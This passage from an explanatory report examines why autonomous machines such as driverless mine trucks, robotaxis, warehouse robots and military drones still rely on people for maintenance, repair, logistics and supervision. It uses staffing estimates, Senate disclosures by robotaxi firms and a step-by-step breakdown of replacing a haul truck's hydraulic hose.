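# Why specialised autonomous machines depend on people for maintenance, repair and logistics, and whether that will change

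## What is the difference between an autonomous machine and a general one?

Specialised autonomous machines are built or trained for one task, or a narrow family of tasks, which they then do without a person at the controls. Examples include robotaxis, warehouse robots, many military drones and the driverless trucks that haul ore in some open-pit mines. These machines do little or none of their own upkeep, so people inspect, clean and repair them, bring fuel and spare parts, and get them moving again when they stop. Distinguishing autonomy from generality makes it easier to explain why these machines can work without a driver but still need a mechanic.

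At Greater Nammuldi, an iron ore mine run by Rio Tinto in Western Australia, more than 50 driverless trucks, each able to carry 300 tonnes, follow pre-defined courses. The BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* describes how lasers and radars at the front and rear detect obstacles, and how a truck stops when it comes upon a fallen rock. The truck cannot move the rock. It also cannot change a tyre, because it has no arm or tools and its software only handles driving. It can drive around the mine all day with nobody in the cab, but if it gets a flat tyre, it has to wait for someone to change it.

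Autonomy is the degree to which a machine does its task without human control. Generality is how wide a range of tasks and conditions it can handle, including ones nobody prepared it for. The truck has a great deal of autonomy but very little generality. A general-purpose robot would be able to do many different physical tasks, including new ones, with little or no rebuilding or retraining.

### Tasks, and the places people prepare for them

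In ordinary speech, a task is a job with a recognisable end, such as taking ore from the digger to the crusher. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a task more strictly, as a state and three rules. The first rule generates situations from the state, the second scores each response to a situation, and the third determines how the response changes the state. For the truck, the situations are stretches of road with other vehicles on them, and the responses are steering, speed, braking and tipping. The truck scores well if it delivers the ore without a collision.

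Spelling the task out in this way shows how engineers can make it easier without improving the machine at all: they can cut down the situations. A prepared environment is a place that people have arranged so that a machine rarely meets anything it is not ready for. The BBC's reporter could enter the autonomous zone at Greater Nammuldi only through a gate, in a vehicle with high-accuracy GPS, after a controller had confirmed over the radio that the vehicle showed up in the virtual system that the trucks rely on. Manually driven trucks work in a different part of the mine. Some of what looks like the truck's competence therefore lies in the fence and the radio procedure. The trade magazine Mine explains the success of driverless haulage in the same terms, by repeatable routes in a controlled setting, and contrasts it with less predictable work such as drilling, blasting and equipment maintenance.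 (The boundary moves. Rio Tinto already runs nearly 40 autonomous drills in the region.)

Hauling is also mostly a matter of moving through space, whereas changing a tyre requires manipulation. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines manipulation as a robot's ability to perceive its surroundings, plan, and control its effectors (its hands or grippers) to change something physically. This includes grasping, inserting, turning, pulling and using tools. A vehicle mostly avoids contact, while a manipulator has to make contact and control it, which makes small errors more serious. A haul truck can stray one millimetre from its course without anyone noticing. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, calculates that when a robot and the object it touches have a combined stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, a position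 error of one millimetre produces a force of about 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a ten-kilogram load.

Transfer means maintaining performance on objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. A robot that has learned to take the wheel nuts off one model of truck shows transfer if it can also remove rusted nuts from another model in a workshop it has never been in. In its review of robot abilities, the research organisation Epoch AI treats transfer as a separate question from reliability or speed, and advises readers not to assume it unless a demonstration shows it. A viewer could learn little about transfer from a video of one successful wheel change.

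### Four systems on two scales

Several rating schemes for robots run from zero or one up to five but measure different things. The SAE levels for driving automation describe who drives and who takes over when something goes wrong. The robot company AgiBot uses levels G1 to G5 to rate how general a robot's abilities are. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) compares both with its own scale for trustworthiness and cautions that the three classify fundamentally different properties. Trustworthiness can be low for a highly general model and high for a narrow industrial system within a tightly limited domain.

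Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score autonomy and generality separately. Their autonomy scale runs from A.0, where the system does only what the person in charge dictates, to A.5, where it needs no oversight. Their generality scale runs from G.0 to G.5. They give a Waymo robotaxi A.4 for autonomy but only G.2 for generality, because everything it does belongs to driving and navigation. ChatGPT-3.5, a 2022 chatbot, gets a lower autonomy score (A.2) but a higher generality score (G.3). The scales overlap somewhat, since the lower steps of the autonomy scale also count tasks (a single automated task at A.1, a range of them at A.2), but the two examples show that one property can be high while the other is low.

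Their generality scale counts cognitive tasks, which limits its use for this subject. The same is true of a well-known definition by Morris and colleagues. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they hold that physical abilities add to a system's generality but are not required for it. A system could score very high on such a scale and be unable to loosen a nut. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) instead proposes a ladder for robots, from single-task machines at L1 to all-purpose ones at L5, with reliable performance on a broad range of unseen tasks beginning at L4. The table below uses generality in this physical sense.

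| System | Autonomy while it works | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| Welding arm in a car factory | Nobody steers it, but it follows a script | Close to nil: the same joint on the same frame |
| Robotaxi | High within its operating conditions (A.4 for Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Low: driving and navigation (G.2) |
| Teleoperated humanoid | Close to nil: a person controls its movements | Possibly wide, but the operator supplies it |
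| Human mechanic | High | Wide: unfamiliar faults, unfamiliar machines, improvised tools |

Whether the welding arm counts as autonomous depends on the definition. Epoch AI uses "autonomous" only for robots that perceive, decide and act without human control, which excludes the scripted arms that make up most industrial robots now in use. A looser definition would include the welding arm because no person guides it during the weld. The choice of definition doesn't change how general the arm is.

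A teleoperated humanoid might fold a shirt in the morning and replace a filter in the afternoon. An onlooker could easily take it for a general-purpose robot, but it can do neither task without its operator. Teleoperation means that a distant person directly controls a machine's movements. It differs from remote assistance, in which a distant person advises a machine that goes on driving or steering itself, as when someone helps a robotaxi at a confusing junction. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) cites a ten-level scale of robot autonomy, on which a teleoperated humanoid sits at the first level, manual control.

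Schemes that rank machines on a single scale have no place for such cases. *A Survey* (2025), on robot learning in simulators and world models, lists autonomy, task handling and adaptability as separate factors but has them increase together, so that full autonomy comes with "universal flexibility". Its levels don't fit the mine truck, which is autonomous but not general, or the teleoperated humanoid, which is general but not autonomous.

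### Why high skill does not imply generality

If a person drives a 300-tonne truck well, we can safely assume they could learn many other tasks, including changing a tyre. We can't assume the same of the truck's software, and Chollet uses chess to explain why. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn. A chess program plays well because its programmers did the thinking beforehand. High skill is therefore good evidence of general ability in a person but, taken alone, poor evidence of it in a machine.

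Chollet separates skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and defines intelligence as that efficiency. He measures it over a stated scope of tasks, taking into account the system's starting knowledge (its priors), the practice or data it receives (its experience), and how far the new situations differ from the old ones. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice on tasks that neither knew in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

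Without those controls, developers can raise a system's skill without improving its ability to generalise. Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores situations with the right action for each. In a new situation, it uses the action stored for the most similar old one. With unlimited data, the table would master any video game, but its ability to generalise would remain tiny. In the same way, a machine could get better at hauling ore for years without getting better at anything else.

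His formal scheme also places the learning in an "intelligent system", which produces a "skill program", a frozen version of what the system can do at one task. The skill program then deals with new situations. In the mine, the truck's driving software is the skill program. The intelligent system is the training process together with the engineers, who would have to resume work if the mine wanted the truck to do something else.

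Chollet's scheme implies, though he does not dwell on it, that a physically general machine needs a wide enough range of movements as well as efficient learning. A skill program picks its outputs from a fixed set of possible responses, which for a robot can be its possible movements. If those are limited to steering, changing speed, braking and tipping, the program cannot undo a wheel nut, however intelligent the system that wrote it.

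Chollet also describes degrees of generalisation. Robustness is the ability to handle new instances of a known kind of task, which is all a mine truck needs to drive a familiar road after rain. Flexibility is the ability to handle a broad category of tasks, including situations the designers could not have foreseen. His examples are a car that can drive itself anywhere and a domestic robot that can enter a strange kitchen and make coffee. A further degree is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, living creatures were the only example he could give of this. A mechanic who works out how to take apart a pump they have never seen before is doing something of this sort.

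Not everyone accepts the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that ARC-AGI, the set of abstract puzzles that applies the definition, is so closely tied to one class of puzzle that it may end up measuring aptitude at that class. Chollet offers the definition as a useful one among several valid ones. These seem fair points about the word "intelligence", but they don't affect the distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire others.

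### What support work consists of

Support work is the human work that keeps a machine running. It has four parts, although real jobs spill over from one into another:

- Maintenance is what people do before a failure: inspecting, cleaning, greasing, and changing parts that wear.
- Repair follows a failure. It includes finding the fault, getting access to it, mending or replacing the part, and checking that the machine works again.
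- Logistics supplies fuel or charge, spare parts and tools, loads and unloads the machine, and brings it to a workshop if it cannot get there itself.
- Supervision means watching the machine, answering its requests for help, recovering it when it is stuck, and deciding whether it should go on running at all.

The support ratio is the number of hours of human support per hour of machine operation, or the number of support staff per machine.

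The frequency of a machine's repairs is usually expressed as its mean time between failures (MTBF), the average operating time between one failure and the next. This figure excludes planned servicing and depends heavily on what the operator counts as a failure. A hypothetical truck that runs for 6,000 hours in a year and fails 12 times has an MTBF of 500 hours. If it ran around the clock and nobody repaired it, it would stop permanently after about three weeks on average. In a fleet of 50 such trucks, one would fail about every ten hours. Each truck could therefore work autonomously for a shift but would depend completely on people for the repairs needed to keep it running for a month.

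A single failure also requires several kinds of work. Somebody has to notice that the truck has stopped, trace the cause, get the right part and fit it, and a delay at any step keeps the truck standing. The work also changes from day to day. There may be a flat tyre and a blocked filter one day, then a chafed cable, a sensor caked in mud and a truck without grip on a wet ramp the next. In this sense, support work is multifunction work. Many of the tasks are simple, but the work is difficult because whoever does it must be ready for all of them, in an order that nobody can schedule.

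### Three meanings of "cannot"

The claim that specialised machines cannot do this work can mean three things. It can mean that no specialised machine can do it today. It can mean that such a machine could do it, but a person does it more cheaply, so nobody has a reason to build or buy one. Or it can mean that no specialised machine could ever do it, however good the engineering.

A working machine that dealt with faults its makers had not picked in advance would refute the claim about technology. The claim about cost can fail without any new invention, because it also depends on wages, danger and distance. At Greater Nammuldi, where nobody lives permanently and every worker flies in, an hour of a mechanic's work costs more than it does in a city.

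The claim of principle is partly true by definition, because a single machine that could do all of a mechanic's varied work would no longer be specialised. But the definition allows a set of specialised machines to divide that work among them. A haul truck cannot change its own tyre, for example, but IndustrySearch's *Haul Truck Wheel Changer* advertises equipment for the job that tightens the wheel nuts to a controlled torque. This is a vendor's description, not a test, and an operator still controls the machine from a distance. Still, the truck's inability to change its own tyre does not show that no specialised machine could change it.

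The definition also does not rule out general-purpose robots, including those that run on robot foundation models (models trained on broad data from many tasks, then adapted to particular ones). A human mechanic is a physical system that already does maintenance and repair. No principle seems to prevent an artificial system from doing the same, so the argument rests mostly on the claims about technology and cost.

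## How much human work stands behind autonomous machines today?

Whether people stay cheaper than machines at support work depends partly on how much of that work there is. Some figures for robotaxis are public because US Senator Edward Markey sent detailed questions to seven companies that run self-driving vehicles in February 2026. The companies gave much more information about the staff who help the cars remotely than about the staff who clean, charge and repair them.

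### How failures turn into jobs

Anyone who knows a fleet's mean time between failures can work out roughly how many technicians it needs. Suppose 1,000 robots each run for 20 hours a day and have an MTBF of 500 hours. Together they run for 20,000 hours a day, so they fail 40 times. If each repair takes one technician two hours, that makes 80 hours of work a day, or ten technicians on eight-hour shifts. For N robots that run h hours a day, with repair time r, MTBF M and shift length s:

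technicians needed each day = (N × h × r) / (M × s)

The support ratio for repairs is r/M, which here comes to 0.004, or about 14 seconds of repair for every hour a robot runs. Even at that ratio, the company needs ten technicians at work every day. With five-day working weeks it has to employ 14, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Doubling the MTBF or halving the repair time would halve that number. A bigger fleet wouldn't lower the ratio, since 2,000 such robots would need 20 technicians a day.

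The formula leaves out planned servicing, cleaning and the time it takes to reach a broken robot. It also assumes that failures occur at a steady rate. If failures happen independently, a fleet that averages 40 a day will have more than 50 on roughly one day in twenty. The company then has to leave some robots out of service or pay for extra technicians who are idle on other days.

Errors too small to count as breakdowns also create work if a person has to fix them. Epoch AI estimates from interviews with roboticists that the robots that pick and unload goods in warehouses are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. Suppose 100 picking arms each handle 300 items an hour for 20 hours a day, or 600,000 items in total. They would get 6,000 items wrong at 99% reliability and 600 at 99.9%. If each error takes a person a minute to fix, that is 100 hours of human work a day at 99% reliability and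 10 hours at 99.9%.

### Remote assistance

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, told CNBC in 2023 that it had used roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, one of the earlier public ratios. It had recently grounded the cars after a collision that injured a pedestrian. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* quotes the exchange with CNBC, including Cruise's claim that staff answered more than 98% of requests within three seconds.

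The New York Times reported that Cruise had about 1.5 workers per car and that workers intervened in some way every 2.5 to five miles. According to Gizmodo, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, largely confirmed these details in an online comment. He said the cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time on average in complex urban driving.

These numbers are more consistent than they first appear. If cars need help 2–4% of the time, 20 of them keep one assistant busy for 40–80% of a shift, and the remaining idle time makes it possible to answer in three seconds. One assistant per 15 to 20 cars is only 0.05 to 0.07 of a person per car at any moment. Even if Cruise employed five people to keep each assistant's position filled around the clock, remote assistance would account for less than a quarter of the 1.5 workers per car, so most of the staff must have been doing other work.

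More recently, Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, answered Markey's questions for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and Ryan McNamara answered them for Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator. In a letter dated 17 February 2026, McNamara wrote that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time. The fleet had just over 3,000 vehicles. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. Waymo (2026) confirms that the 70 include its Event Response Team, the senior US staff who deal with collisions, the police and towing.

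Dividing one figure by the other gives about 43 vehicles per agent, more than twice Cruise's ratio. But Cruise's spokesperson was talking about cars on the road, while Waymo's 3,000 vehicles include those parked at a depot. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week. If they average 15 miles an hour, including stops at traffic lights, they spend some 267,000 hours a week driving, which means about 1,600 are on the road at an average moment. That is roughly 23 cars per agent. At an average of 20 miles an hour, it would be 17, within Cruise's range. The speed is a guess, so Waymo may have made progress since Cruise's day, but the figure of 43 is weak evidence of it.

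Waymo has 70 remote agents on duty at once, although King (2026), in *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, wrote that it employs only 70. Filling 70 seats for all 168 hours of the week takes 11,760 hours of work, so Waymo or its contractors would need at least 294 people working 40-hour weeks. Spread over 400,000 trips a week, those hours come to about 1.8 minutes of an agent's paid time per trip, including waiting.

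### Why remote help shrinks per vehicle

A large fleet needs fewer remote agents per car than a small one, even if the software is no better. Suppose each car needs help 3% of the time, at random. A fleet of 20 usually needs at most one agent at a time, but the company must keep about three on duty to have someone free for nearly every request, or one agent for every seven cars. In a fleet of 1,000, an average of 30 cars need help at once, and about 46 agents will cover almost every peak, or one for every 22 cars. A large fleet's peaks are smaller relative to its average, so the company pays for less idle time.

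The software is also improving. McNamara wrote that requests per mile have fallen materially and that the driving system resolves the vast majority of them before an agent has answered, but he gave no rate. Motional, another of the seven companies, reported that unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6% now. If the number of other requests had stayed constant, the total would have fallen by almost nine-tenths. But Motional gave only the shares, so the number of other requests may have grown.

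A single event can leave many cars needing help at once, so the assumption above that they need it independently doesn't always hold. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* describes a large power outage in San Francisco that left numerous robotaxis standing in busy streets. On 4 July 2026, gridlock in the same city drained the batteries of Waymo cars and stranded some of them, according to AV Club's *Read This*. On such days a company needs many more people than it does on average, and some of them have to go to the cars.

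Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. A shortage of staff time can therefore keep working robotaxis out of service.

Regulators could also stop the ratio from falling. Rogelberg (2026), in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*, reports on a proposed Minneapolis ordinance that would require paid human "safety monitors" inside the cars. That would bring the support ratio to at least one hour of human work per hour of driving, even if the software could drive without help.

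### The people who touch the cars

Waymo's remote agents sometimes check through a camera whether a car is clean. If it isn't, the car has to go to a depot, where somebody wipes the seats.

McNamara described the remote agents as a small part of the staff behind the fleet. He listed mechanics, electricians who build and maintain the chargers, service specialists who get the cars ready for passengers, security guards and facilities managers, and he claimed hundreds of job opportunities in the cities Waymo serves. Fortune (2026) reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has also argued that the company has not eliminated jobs in its established markets, and that people still rotate the tyres and work on the vehicles. These claims of a small remote staff and a large local one may both be true, but Waymo has a reason to make them, because the first makes its cars look autonomous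 and the second makes it look like a good employer.

King reports that each depot has about 70 workers, employed through the contractor Transdev at $29 an hour, and that the fleet they serve had grown to more than 3,800 vehicles by September 2026. Herger (2026), an outside observer, filmed one depot early on a Wednesday afternoon and counted about 200 vehicles (*Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*).

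If the depot served only those 200 cars and had the typical 70 workers, it would have about one worker for every three cars. With 40-hour weeks and Waymo's average of 133 trips per car per week, that would be a little over six minutes of depot work per trip. The depot probably serves more cars than were there at one moment. If it serves 400, the estimate is about three minutes. Both figures exceed the 1.8 minutes of remote assistance. The estimate combines numbers from different months and possibly different depots, so only its rough size is reliable.

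Most of the evidence about what the work is like comes from one person, an anonymous contractor who had worked at Waymo depots across San Francisco. Reist (2026) interviewed the contractor for *Cleaning Up Poop*, and the problems described included human faeces on the back seat. AV Club retold the interview and King's article seems to draw on it too, so the three articles should not be counted as independent sources. Reist's publication is also openly hostile to Waymo. Still, it is not surprising that passengers make a mess when there is no driver to stop them, and a human taxi driver would have dealt with much of it without anyone recording it as support work.

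Some of Waymo's cars also need a person to close a door that a passenger has left open, and they cannot drive until someone does. Gioino (2026), in *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid*, found that the company was paying gig workers up to $24 to close one, which may be more than a short ride brings in. The job takes a second or two and almost anyone can do it, but somebody has to be there. These gig workers would not appear in any count of Waymo's employees.

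Recovering a car from the roadside can also require people on site, with heavier equipment. Waymo's Event Response Team can arrange a tow, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), but someone else has to bring the truck. Motional may send field staff when its remote agents cannot resolve a problem. Tesla has gone further in replacing such visits with teleoperation. As a last resort, its operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, which Tesla justifies partly as a way to avoid waiting for a first responder or company representative. Remote driving can move a working car out of the way, but it cannot fix a flat tyre or recharge an empty battery.

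### Support that grows with the fleet

The difference between remote and physical help matters more as fleets grow. An agent in Michigan can advise a car in Phoenix and, seconds later, one in Los Angeles, but a cleaner can work on only one car at a time, and every car needs cleaning regardless of the fleet's size.

| Support work | What determines the amount | What probably happens if the fleet doubles |
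|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Requests per mile, plus spare staff for peaks | Grows, but by less than double |
| Cleaning | Trips and the behaviour of passengers | Roughly doubles |
| Charging | Miles driven | Roughly doubles |
| Tyres, parts and repairs | Miles driven, and the age of the vehicles | Roughly doubles, and rises again as the fleet ages |
| Roadside recovery | Breakdowns, and events that stop many cars at once | Roughly doubles on ordinary days |

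The physical work also has some economies of scale. A large depot can keep more spare parts in stock, and its mechanics see the same fault more often. These savings seem smaller than those from pooling remote agents, since a seat takes just as long to clean in a large depot as in a small one. If requests for remote help keep falling while each car needs as much cleaning and repair as before, a growing share of the human work behind robotaxis will be physical.

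The Chamber of Progress, a US technology industry group, estimates that there will be about 190 workers for every 1,000 autonomous vehicles "produced/serviced annually", according to a summary by AllMind AI, a market news service. This seems to mean workers per 1,000 vehicles added each year, rather than one worker for roughly every five cars in service. The same summary gives 114,000 jobs for nine million vehicles deployed over 15 years, which is 600,000 vehicles a year, and 190 workers per 1,000 of those is exactly 114,000. Measured against all nine million vehicles, the estimate is fewer than 13 workers per 1,000, far below what the depot figures suggest for today's fleets.

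### What the companies keep to themselves

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, lists as its first finding that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Aurora replied that the frequency "varies". Waymo treated its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential business information, though its letter contains the two numbers needed for a rough estimate. May Mobility argued that no standard exists for such figures and that comparisons could mislead.

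May Mobility's point is valid, though it also suits the company. An intervention can be a glance at a camera image, an approved lane change or a long session dealing with a blocked road, and a company can lower its count by changing the definition, for example by excluding requests that the car withdraws after two seconds. Hours worked would be a better measure because they include waiting and do not depend on how a company defines a request, but none of the companies gave those either.

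Even a full set of intervention rates would leave out most of the physical work. To compare two robotaxi fleets, an analyst would need the hours people spend on cleaning, repair, charging and recovery per vehicle-hour, including the hours of contractors and gig workers. Waymo uses outside firms for its depots and for its remote agents abroad, so its own payroll would understate the total. The analyst would also need to know the age of each fleet, because new cars break down less. Without such figures, nobody outside the companies can say whether one robotaxi needs less human support than another, or whether the total is falling.

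Low staffing also does not guarantee good autonomy. Markey's office cites a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote agent had given the car incorrect information. Waymo's system is supposed to refuse unsafe suggestions. A company that rushed its agents to improve its staffing ratio might well get more such mistakes, which the ratio would not measure.

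### Mines, warehouses and pavements

The trucks at the Greater Nammuldi mine no longer have drivers, but the mine still has controllers and mechanics. Take the hypothetical fleet of 50 trucks used above, each running 6,000 hours a year and failing 12 times. Driving them by hand would take 300,000 hours of work a year. If each failure took 20 hours of labour to repair, repairs would add 12,000 hours, or about 4% of the total. Automation removes the driving hours but leaves the repair hours unchanged, so repair goes from a small part of the work to most of what remains.

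Warehouses use many more machines. According to Epoch AI, Amazon has deployed over a million robotic units, most of them with limited autonomy. With the same MTBF, repair time and running hours as in the example above, a million robots would have 40,000 failures a day and need 10,000 technicians on duty. With an MTBF of 5,000 hours, they would need 1,000 technicians. These figures show why a company with so many robots would care a great deal about reliability, but they are not estimates of Amazon's workforce.

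Much of the help that warehouse robots need is unrelated to breakdowns. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows items, calls a person when it meets something it can't handle. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads boxes from containers, is autonomous only while unloading, so an employee has to bring it to the right place first. Warehouses still use both robots because a person who helps for a minute now and then can look after several machines.

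Robots that deliver food along pavements earn little per delivery, so their operators can afford less of such help. Epoch AI lists these robots as commercially deployed in multiple cities. At the $29 an hour that King reports for depot work, five minutes of human help per delivery would cost about $2.40 in wages alone. A robotaxi company can absorb that more easily on a long trip than a delivery company can on a food order. The delivery company also needs someone nearby whenever a robot tips over or gets stuck on a kerb. This favours dense areas with many orders, such as university campuses, where one worker can reach many robots quickly.

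### Military machines

Armed forces have the same needs under worse conditions. *In a Robot War, Kill the Humans*, a 2020 opinion article in Defense One, points out that human maintainers inspect and repair robots returning from combat, and that the bases where the robots are stationed need their own staff. The article also cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that the pilots who fly American drones remotely were understaffed and overstressed.

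Military drones need many people partly because they often have to watch an area without a break. Keeping one seat on the ground filled for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so a drone with a pilot and a sensor operator needs a crew of at least eight or nine. If analysts, mission staff and technicians fill eight more seats, the total reaches 42, before allowing for leave or training. The patrol may also need several aircraft, so that one can take over while another refuels or undergoes maintenance. More autonomy can reduce the number of pilots by letting one person manage several drones, but the patrol still needs analysts and ground crew.

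In *Sustaining Machines*, a 2021 talk on military logistics, Beaumont expects autonomy to shift labour from the battlefield to depots, bases and industry. He cites the American M1A1 Abrams tank as a precedent. Its designers wanted it to need fewer people and less maintenance, and crews found it simple to operate. But it was difficult to repair, and the US Army had to buy new test equipment, create new technical specialities and build a bureaucracy to supply the parts. The tank was not autonomous, so this is only an analogy, but it shows that a machine can become easier to use and harder to support at the same time.

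Disposable machines need no repair, but people have to keep replacing them. Ten months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Beaumont considered such machines too expensive to be realistic except for very small loads, though he expected cheaper production to change that. Both sides in the war have since used large numbers of cheap drones that fly into their targets. The MTBF of such a drone hardly matters as long as it survives one flight. The labour goes into making, transporting, arming and launching its replacement. If each launch took a two-person team half an hour, 100 launches a day would take 100 person-hours every day.

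## What does a repair job demand that a production task does not?

People still do the physical side of support, even though factories have used robots for physical work for decades. A robot that can fit a hydraulic hose to a new haul truck on an assembly line may not be able to replace the same hose after it bursts, because fitting the hose is only one step of the repair and most of the other steps have no counterpart on the line.

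### Replacing one hose

A haul truck raises its bed with hydraulic cylinders. A pump forces oil into them through flexible hoses, which eventually chafe, crack or burst. The table lists what a mechanic needs at each step of replacing a hose, although in practice the steps overlap. For example, a nut that won't turn may send the mechanic back to remove another guard.

| Step | Perception | Knowledge | Dexterity | Judgement |
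|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | Fresh oil, a bed that rises slowly | How this truck normally moves and sounds | Wiping a surface clean to look again | Can the truck finish its shift? |
| Diagnose it | Where the oil comes out, not where it drips | The route of the oil through the truck | Moving hoses aside to look behind them | Hose, fitting, seal or pump? |
| Find the part | Length, diameter and thread | Pressure ratings and substitutes | Measuring the old hose in place | Is a near match safe? |
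| Gain access | What is in the way | What comes off, and in what order | Undoing bolts in tight spaces, sometimes by touch | Remove an obstacle or work around it? |
| Make the machine safe | Gauges, raised parts | Where energy is still stored | Placing props, locking controls, releasing pressure | Can anything still move? |
| Remove the hose | How the nut responds to the spanner | How threads seize and strip | Pulling hard without slipping | More force, another method, or cut it off? |
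| Fit the new one | Dirt, twists in the hose | The right route and tightness | Starting a thread by feel | Will the hose rub on anything? |
| Test | Leaks, noise, jerky movement | What air in the oil does | Working the controls gently | Has the cause gone, or only the leak? |
| Record | What differed from the manual | What the next mechanic will need | Writing or typing | What is worth mentioning? |

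Somebody at the mine has to notice that a truck needs a new hose, whereas on the assembly line the production plan already calls for one. Mining Monthly's *Hose hazards hurt miners* lists signs of trouble such as exposed reinforcement wires, leaks, corroded fittings and a build-up of dirt or grease. The dirt can also hide the other signs. Oil often runs along the frame before it drips, so the wettest spot may be some way from the leak. The mechanic can't safely feel for the leak with a bare hand, because a fine jet of pressurised oil can enter the body and damage tissue.

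A production robot takes each hose from a tray that is always in the same place. A repair mechanic first has to identify the hose, which may not match the parts list if somebody fitted a different one years ago.

Making the truck safe is probably the step at which a wrong judgement does the most harm. Oil at 200 bar pushing on a piston 20 centimetres across can hold up about 64 tonnes. If a mechanic disconnects a hose that keeps this oil in the cylinder, the load comes down unless a valve or a prop stops it. In 2021, a mechanic with 17 years of experience died when the bed of a haul truck collapsed on him during maintenance, according to a *Fatality Alert* from MSHA, the US mine safety regulator. MSHA advises never relying on hydraulics to support a load. It also reports that in 2001 a mechanic with three days' mining experience died after disconnecting the pressure line of a raised loader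 boom while preparing to work on a wheel.

Knowing the general rules does not always prevent such accidents. The sawmill worker in Safety+Health's *FACE Report* loosened the wrong hydraulic line. AMSJ's *Equipment falls and fatally pins worker* describes a man who was replacing a loader's main hydraulic hose. He had released the residual pressure and used a second machine to position the boom, but the boom fell and killed him. A mechanic has to work out where a particular machine, in its current position, still stores energy. Engineers can avoid that problem in production by having a robot fit the hose before anyone fills the system with oil. The accidents are also a good reason to want a robot for repair work, since the loss would be only financial if it were crushed.

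Removing the old hose has no equivalent in ordinary production. In *Longwall High-Pressure Hosing*, a maintenance bulletin about hoses in underground coal mines, Bell (2009) notes that dust and corrosion commonly clog the hose ends and make them hard to take off. Forcing fittings together with hammers or chisels can cause tiny cracks, which may later spread. Heat can loosen a seized nut, but MSHA's *Fatality Alert* (2025) warns against applying it near pressurised hydraulic lines. The mechanic therefore has to choose a method that frees the nut without creating a new fault or danger.

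Fitting the new hose is the step most like production, but the mechanic may have to work with a dirty thread behind a bracket, while a production robot gets a clean one in a known position. The final production test has to show that a truck meets its specification, but a repaired truck may pass the same test and still have the original problem. If the old hose burst because it rubbed against a bracket, a new hose on the same route will hold pressure during the test and burst in a few months.

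### A machine in an unknown state

Engineers can program a robot on a truck production line because they know the state of the truck at every stage. But a broken truck differs from its drawings in ways nobody has recorded. A nut may have seized, a bolt head may be too worn to grip, or an earlier mechanic may have used the wrong seal.

The number of possible states grows quickly with the number of parts involved. If a mechanic has to undo ten fittings, and each can be free, stiff or seized, there are 3¹⁰ (59,049) combinations, too many to write a separate procedure for each. A robot that could treat each fitting separately would need only three responses. That approach fails when one fitting affects the next, as when a seized nut forces the mechanic to cut the hose and then replace the damaged joint behind it.

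Often the only way to learn the state of a part is to try to move it. A camera can show rust on a nut but not whether the nut will turn. A mechanic pulls on the spanner and feels whether the nut gives way, stays put or springs back. If it springs back, the bolt may be twisting and about to snap. A robot needs hands and touch sensors good enough to do the same.

People cause some of these surprises themselves. In *Meet Your Robotic Coworkers*, an article from about 2019 by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, an ExxonMobil adviser attributes 40 to 70 percent of reliability problems in factories to human variability and error. That is one adviser's estimate, but it suggests that repair robots could have an advantage, because a robot that tightened every nut to the right torque and logged its work would leave fewer surprises for whoever worked on the machine next.

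Repair jobs also repeat much less often than production tasks. In the earlier hypothetical fleet, 50 trucks each fail 12 times a year, which makes 600 failures. If half of these belong to ten common types and the rest are spread evenly over 150 rarer ones, each common type comes up 30 times a year and each rarer type twice. A production robot that repeats a one-minute task for 20 hours a day makes 1,200 attempts in that day, twice the mine's total number of repairs in a year. Its engineers can adjust the program after each bad attempt and soon see whether the change helped.

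Inspection is closer to production in this respect. ASME explains that a robot can run the same check on the same point of a pipeline every time, whereas even routine maintenance varies and often involves some surprises.

### A robot that changes a valve

Christian Friedrich and his colleagues in Germany tried to build a robot that could plan its own maintenance work. *Efficient task and path planning for maintenance automation using a robot system* (Friedrich, Csiszar and colleagues, 2025) describes the planning method, and *Maintenance automation* (Friedrich, Gulde and colleagues, 2025) describes the complete robot. Both papers appeared online in 2025, but the first manuscript is dated February 2017 and the second January 2022. In the first, the researchers observed that factories had many automatic ways to detect a fault but none to restore the machine.

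The planner starts from the engineering drawings. For each part, it represents all the directions in which the part could move as a sphere, and every contact with a neighbouring part rules some of them out. A block that rests on a flat surface can move up or sideways but not down, which leaves half of the sphere. The directions that remain after all the contacts are included show how the part can come out. The planner then builds a sequence from four kinds of action: move, twist, pull and put. To take out a screw, for instance, the robot twists it and then pulls it.

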